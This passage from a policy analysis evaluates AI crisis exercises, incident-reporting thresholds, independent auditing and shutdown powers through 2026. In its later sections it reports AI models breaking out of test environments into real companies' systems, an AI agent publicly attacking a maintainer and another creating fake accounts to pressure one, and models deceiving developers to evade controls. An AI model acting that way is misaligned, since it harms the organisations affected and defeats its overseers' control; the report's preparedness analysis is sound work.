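The officials were also judging their own work. Emory and Holmes spoke more than a year after the events they described, and an elected politician has an interest in saying that the government moved fast. Nobody can observe how New Mexico would have responded in 2020 without the exercise, so the best available test would be to compare the 12 participating states with the others. Researchers could count the days from each state's first case to the opening of its joint information centre, or to its first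 complete request for federal supplies. States that volunteer for exercises may be better organised to begin with, so the researchers would also need to compare how the two groups had performed in earlier emergencies. If the other 11 states were no faster than average, New Mexico's speed probably came from something other than the exercise.

Similar claims from elsewhere have the same weakness. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, reports that countries credited joint exercises with improving their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. Participants rated the exercises it describes lowest on identifying important gaps. This suggests that the exercises may have helped mainly by letting officials in neighbouring countries get to know each other, rather than by finding problems.

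*Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, credits the American victory at Midway in 1942 partly to years of wargames in which naval officers had learned to use aircraft carriers independently of battleships. The games may well have mattered, but American codebreakers had also worked out where the Japanese fleet was going. ARI also complains that the Pentagon doesn't systematically analyse what its wargames achieve or require standard reports of their results. Without such records, people can cite the games that came before a victory and overlook the rest.

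### Delays that nobody noticed

Exercises are just as easy to underrate, because failures get more scrutiny than successes. A public inquiry can spend years finding out why preparations failed and people died, but nobody investigates when a fire engine arrives on time. Winchester Accord is well known because the fire service came late a year afterwards. The blood supply problems that Manchester's hospitals fixed in the spring of 2017 would probably have gone unrecorded if researchers hadn't interviewed the staff.

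This distorts studies of recurring lessons in particular. Suppose a city's exercises reveal 100 problems and the city fixes 60. The next emergency exposes the other 40, and the official report lists them. A reader who compares the two lists will see that every problem in the report is an old one and may conclude that the city never learns, although it fixed more than half. Donahue and Tuohy's method can't rule this out, because they started from reports of what had gone wrong or seemed important in real incidents. Researchers can avoid this by starting from the exercise and following every finding forward, including the ones that never caused trouble again.

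The bias also affects budgets. *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise* (Irons, 2006) quotes the management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, who argue that people don't want to pay to prevent a problem they have never experienced. A successful fix makes this worse because it removes the experience that would have justified the spending. In the invented health department, an official who cut the on-call deputies would save money at once, and the three-day wait might not return until the next emergency.

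Donahue and Tuohy's incident managers wanted reports to cover near misses as well as failures. In aviation, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers already report near misses through a confidential system. An emergency agency could do the same for delays with a simple log. In the invented department, staff would note each time a deputy approved an urgent order while the director was away, and how long the approval took.

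## What governments and AI companies changed after the AI exercises

Organisers of AI exercises rarely publish what became of their findings. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the main exception. It announced in advance that an exercise would contribute to a playbook, so anyone can check whether it did.

### CISA's exercise and its playbook

In June 2024, CISA gathered more than 50 AI experts from governments and companies at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, for a four-hour tabletop exercise about a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* lists Amazon Web Services and Palantir among the other participants. CISA kept the scenario secret. Clayton Romans, an official in the CISA unit that works with companies, said the exercise helped the agency work out whom to contact at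 each company in an AI incident, and helped the companies work out whom to contact in the government.

CISA held a second exercise in September 2024 and published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, seven months after the session in Reston. It had planned to publish the playbook by the end of 2024. The playbook explains what information companies can share with CISA about attacks and weaknesses, and what CISA will do with it. All of this is voluntary, and the playbook sets no reporting deadlines.

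In *Thoughts*, Lucas, who took part in the first exercise, praised the way CISA ran it but argued that "information sharing" was too broad a problem. The members of a group like this may be each other's customers, suppliers and competitors. Lucas suspected that companies withhold information because sharing it seems riskier than it is worth, and that a lack of channels may not be the real obstacle. If so, knowing whom to call saves an hour or two of searching, but companies lose more time beforehand deciding whether to call at all.

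The playbook has been used at least once since, for a workshop on AI incidents that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, held on 14 May 2026. In their slides for the workshop, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) borrowed the playbook's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident, which covers attacks on AI systems. They proposed a second category for harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction, and asked whether existing guidance was sufficient. The playbook's definition fits the theft of an AI model, but is a poor fit for a model that breaks into another company's computers during a test, which happened several times that summer.

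There seems to be no public record of anyone following the playbook in a real emergency. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, warns that attackers are using AI agents to break into more organisations, faster. By then, CISA had responded to many such incidents in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. The alert's list of recommended resources doesn't include the playbook, but this proves little because the alert is about attacks carried out with AI and the playbook is mainly about attacks on AI. However, CISA also urged organisations to write and rehearse playbooks for this kind of intrusion, so it evidently didn't think the existing one was enough.

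CISA may also have lost some of the contacts it made in 2024, and companies that learned in Reston to call the agency may now need to call someone else. In October 2026, CISA was still recovering from major workforce cuts (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). A week later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was missing from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force. Experts warned that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure.

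### The US Army's exercises with technology executives

The US Army's first AI exercise led to a programme for adopting AI, not for handling an AI crisis. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll hosted about 15 chief executives for the exercise in September 2025. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the session launched Project ARIA, which is meant to supply AI to units in the field, automate budgeting and manage supply chains.

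In the second exercise, on 27 April 2026, fourteen senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike spent half a day at the Pentagon working through a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific. In the scenario, an adversary used AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting faster than human defenders could respond. The executives had to name existing AI tools that would help, and discussed policies that might stop the Army from adopting them.

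Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the Army's cyber command, left the exercise with 19 points for improvement, none of them a specific product. The Army planned to start pilots of promising tools within 30 to 90 days, so the last should have begun by 26 July. Its account dates from 4 May, a week after the exercise, which is too early to show whether all the pilots began. Pilots would show that defenders had become faster only if the Army timed the defenders before and after.

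The choice of participants limited what the Army could learn from the exercise. Executives whose companies sell AI security tools are likely to conclude that the Army needs more of these tools, and the Army had set up the event to speed up adoption. The executives were less likely to ask who can order an AI system to stop, or how the Army would notice that one of its own systems had gone wrong.

### Escalation thresholds in law

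European officials in RAND's exercise lost time because they had no agreed threshold for a national crisis. Two laws now set thresholds for reporting AI incidents to the authorities, though neither requires a cabinet to meet. The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", and SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents".

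Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined how well such thresholds work. They wrote eight criteria, based on rules from public health, finance and other fields, and applied them to ten incidents. For each incident, they asked whether the criteria would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. The method came partly from cybersecurity tabletop exercises.

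An assessor using the criteria first checks whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether it is in scope. Three kinds of event then trigger escalation at once, even if nobody has been hurt: theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a developer's loss of control over a model, and AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For anything else, the assessor checks whether the incident belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is on a five-point scale, and whether the incident crosses borders, is reversible, or was a near miss. The assessor then chooses "escalate" if the incident needs international coordination, "alert" if other countries should know about it, and "discard" if neither applies.

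Gomez and colleagues rated five of the ten incidents as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, and less well for harm that accumulates. At its peak, for example, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues rated this as escalate after grouping the images together, but they report that it reached only level 3 in each category, below the threshold of level 4, when they used the scale's numerical descriptions. The result therefore depended on the assessors' judgement.

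They found larger gaps in the two laws, which mostly require a company to report only after harm has occurred. Suppose somebody steals a model's weights on 1 March and uses them to injure people on 1 June. According to Gomez and colleagues, the theft alone doesn't count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The law as enacted gives developers 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15 days would therefore start in June, after the government had lost three months of warning. Gomez and colleagues found only one trigger in either law that works without confirmed harm, which is SB 53's trigger for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

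SB 53 sets clear but very high numerical thresholds: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The EU's financial rules set much lower thresholds for computer failures, including disruption to over 100,000 clients, an interruption of more than 24 hours and losses above €100,000. Gomez and colleagues prefer thresholds of this sort because a firm can check them quickly against its own records.

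Near misses are another gap. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require companies to report them. One of their ten incidents, in which an AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its contribution, counted as an alert under the criteria. In July 2026, during a UK government test, a different AI submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. An earlier alert might not have prevented this, but testers would have known what to watch for.

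Even the new criteria exclude a case that matters for response time. OpenAI allegedly didn't tell the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The case is excluded because AI didn't cause the shooting, but the company may have had the first usable warning.

An AI takeoff might also fail to trigger thresholds based on separate events, because progress could speed up for months without any single incident. For other continuous harms, Gomez and colleagues propose escalating when the harm exceeds an agreed tolerance, as banks do with fraud losses. That approach might work here too. A government could ask AI companies each month how much AI is speeding up their research, and convene its crisis committee if the figure doubles within a quarter. The companies would have to measure the speedup in the same way, which they don't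 yet do.

Ten incidents are a small sample, and other assessors might have rated some of them differently. Gomez and colleagues suggest testing the criteria in tabletop exercises with people from different organisations. This would be a good use of an exercise, since players could work on a rule's exact wording and find out where they disagree before an emergency.

Agencies can also set thresholds for their own staff. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, November 2026) describes guidance on what CISA's senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond. Such guidance could save time if it spares a junior analyst from deciding whether something is worth waking the director for.

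### Independent testers

Players in several exercises couldn't check what an AI developer told them. The US government's main response to this problem is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter.) On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

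These commitments each have a deadline and someone responsible for meeting it, which most of HHS's recommendations after Crimson Contagion lacked. But they are voluntary, and as of 5 December neither deadline has passed. The auditors are due a month before the standards, so they may have to start without an agreed list of what to check. Because the companies hire the auditors, they will help officials in a crisis only if they can talk to the government directly.

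In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, for this work, and ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity firms. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, because the tests produce too much data for people to read. An outside auditor would have the same amount of data to review and would probably need AI too.

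In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds sent a letter urging the Trump administration to mandate safety standards and independent tests (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). The letter has no legal force.

Britain has more capacity because its AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the government. The institute helped RAND develop the European exercise, but it was already testing models before then, so the exercise can't be the reason Britain has that capacity.

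### Information from developers

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It contains ten practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The reporting practices include notifying the government, coordinating with affected parties and informing the public. The agencies also define a "control incident", in which an AI agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls. The 2025 playbook's definition had left out this kind of event.

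The practices are also voluntary, and a company has reasons to keep quiet about an AI it couldn't control. Gomez and colleagues call this a detection asymmetry, in which developers see most of the early signs but have the least incentive to report them.

In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, but the deadline was not enforceable for about four years. Industry groups objected to the scope of the proposed rules, and the administration postponed them until May 2026, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. The Department of Homeland Security has also planned a centre for sharing information about AI security, which could receive companies' reports but would give them no incentive to submit any.

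Faster incident reports, such as those due within 24 hours, would help only if the recipients could use them. In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries met in London to discuss serious AI incidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of the meeting, concludes that few regulators have both the technical knowledge to understand developers' reports and the legal power to respond.

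### The power to order a shutdown

In Robot Insurgency, players doubted that the government could shut down selected machines. The October guidance leaves shutdowns to the companies. It encourages each company to write a policy on when to take a model or test offline, and calls for top executives who have heard about the risks to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

That advice could delay a pause. If an engineer has to brief an executive before stopping a test at night, the AI keeps running during the briefing. A company could avoid this by letting the engineer on duty stop any test at once and requiring an executive's approval only to restart it. CISA's November alert takes this approach for ordinary networks, advising organisations to name people who may carry out containment measures that managers have approved and tested beforehand.

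Neither document gives the US government the power to order a shutdown. The EU AI Act, which is binding law, lets the European Commission require a company to withdraw a model from the market. But this power applies to products, so it would be of little use against a model that a company is still training or using only internally, which is where the first signs of a takeoff would probably appear.

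### A channel to China

The Robot Insurgency players had also wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI. Neither the accord's published deadlines nor the October guidance provides for one. The nearest thing is a proposal UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham made on 30 November 2026. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, which includes China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

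An agreement to disclose incidents could become the basis for a channel, but the players wanted something narrower and faster. Two officials with each other's phone numbers and permission to talk would be a start, and their governments could arrange that without waiting for the rest of the G20.

Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and it could settle in advance which minister decides what. Britain's ministerial committee on pandemic influenza stopped meeting within months of Cygnus, so it will be worth checking whether the new committee keeps meeting. A British AI law is further off, because Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*.

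| Gap | Main measure by early December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation thresholds | Reporting triggers in the EU AI Act and SB 53 | Law |
| Independent technical capacity | Outside auditors at six companies by 31 December | Voluntary |
| Information from developers | EU AI Act and SB 53; US guidance on notifying the government | Law; voluntary |
| Power to order a shutdown | Withdrawal from the EU market; companies' own shutdown policies | Law; voluntary |
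| Channel to China | Manchester Compact | Proposed |

No public account appears to credit an exercise with any of these measures. Johnson presents the October guidance as following the summer's incidents. Officials who had taken part in exercises may have helped write it, and its advice on shutdowns and notification resembles what players had asked for. But an agency that had just watched AI models break into real companies would probably have written much the same guidance without any exercise. Drafts or interviews with officials could show whether the exercises contributed.

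### How long the 2026 incidents took

During the summer of 2026, AI models from several companies got out of their testing environments and entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN reported a similar case at Meta in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express reported one at Google in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. The test in which an AI pressured a software maintainer took place at the UK AI Security Institute in July, and the institute published its analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's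 incident*, in October.

In the same month, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, had to fix two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them with the help of AI models from OpenAI and Google. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* dates the fixes to 21 October.

| Case | Detection | Notification | Containment | Disclosure |
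|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four incidents | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July to 9 September |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By August |
| Google | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By September |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unclear, test in July | Unclear | Unclear | Analysis in October |
| PHP flaws | Unclear | Before 21 October | Fixes available 21 October | 21 October, after a leak |

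Most of the firm dates in the table are for disclosure, the step that matters least for containing the danger. A company might have stopped its model within minutes and spent weeks writing the announcement, or the model might have been active for weeks before anyone noticed. Calculating a response time would require the companies to publish when the model first left the test, when somebody noticed, when they told the affected organisation and when they cut off the model's access.

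The worst delay may have been in detecting the escapes. Johnson reports that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. If so, the companies were slower than the known cases suggest, because response times leave out escapes that nobody has noticed yet. Most AI exercises skip detection, but the companies had to find the escapes in their own records.

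The US government's response is easier to date. The White House accord came 61 days after Anthropic's first disclosure on 30 July, and the October guidance came after 78 days. The six companies are supposed to have auditors by day 154, and the standards for internal controls are due on day 185. Some officials may have known about the problem earlier, in which case the real delays were longer. The accord covers more than these incidents and may have had other causes.

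Seventy-eight days is quick for three agencies to agree on a document, but it would take up one to three turns in the AI Futures Project's exercise. If AI research were going ten times faster than today, those 78 days would bring more than two years of progress at today's pace. Companies still had to put the advice into practice after the agencies published it.

The response to the PHP flaws was faster, and some of it didn't depend on the fixes. Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before websites could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. This was disruptive, but each organisation could do it alone and undo it later. By 26 October, five days after the fixes came out, attackers had broken into decoy servers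 that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of mass attacks.

Each website stayed vulnerable until its owner installed the fix, so response times varied, and some sites may still be vulnerable. The public accounts don't link the quick response to an exercise. PHP's developers and large websites regularly repair security flaws, which could explain their speed equally well. An organisation that did rehearse could check whether the rehearsal helped by comparing how long its staff took to restrict access in the drill and in October.
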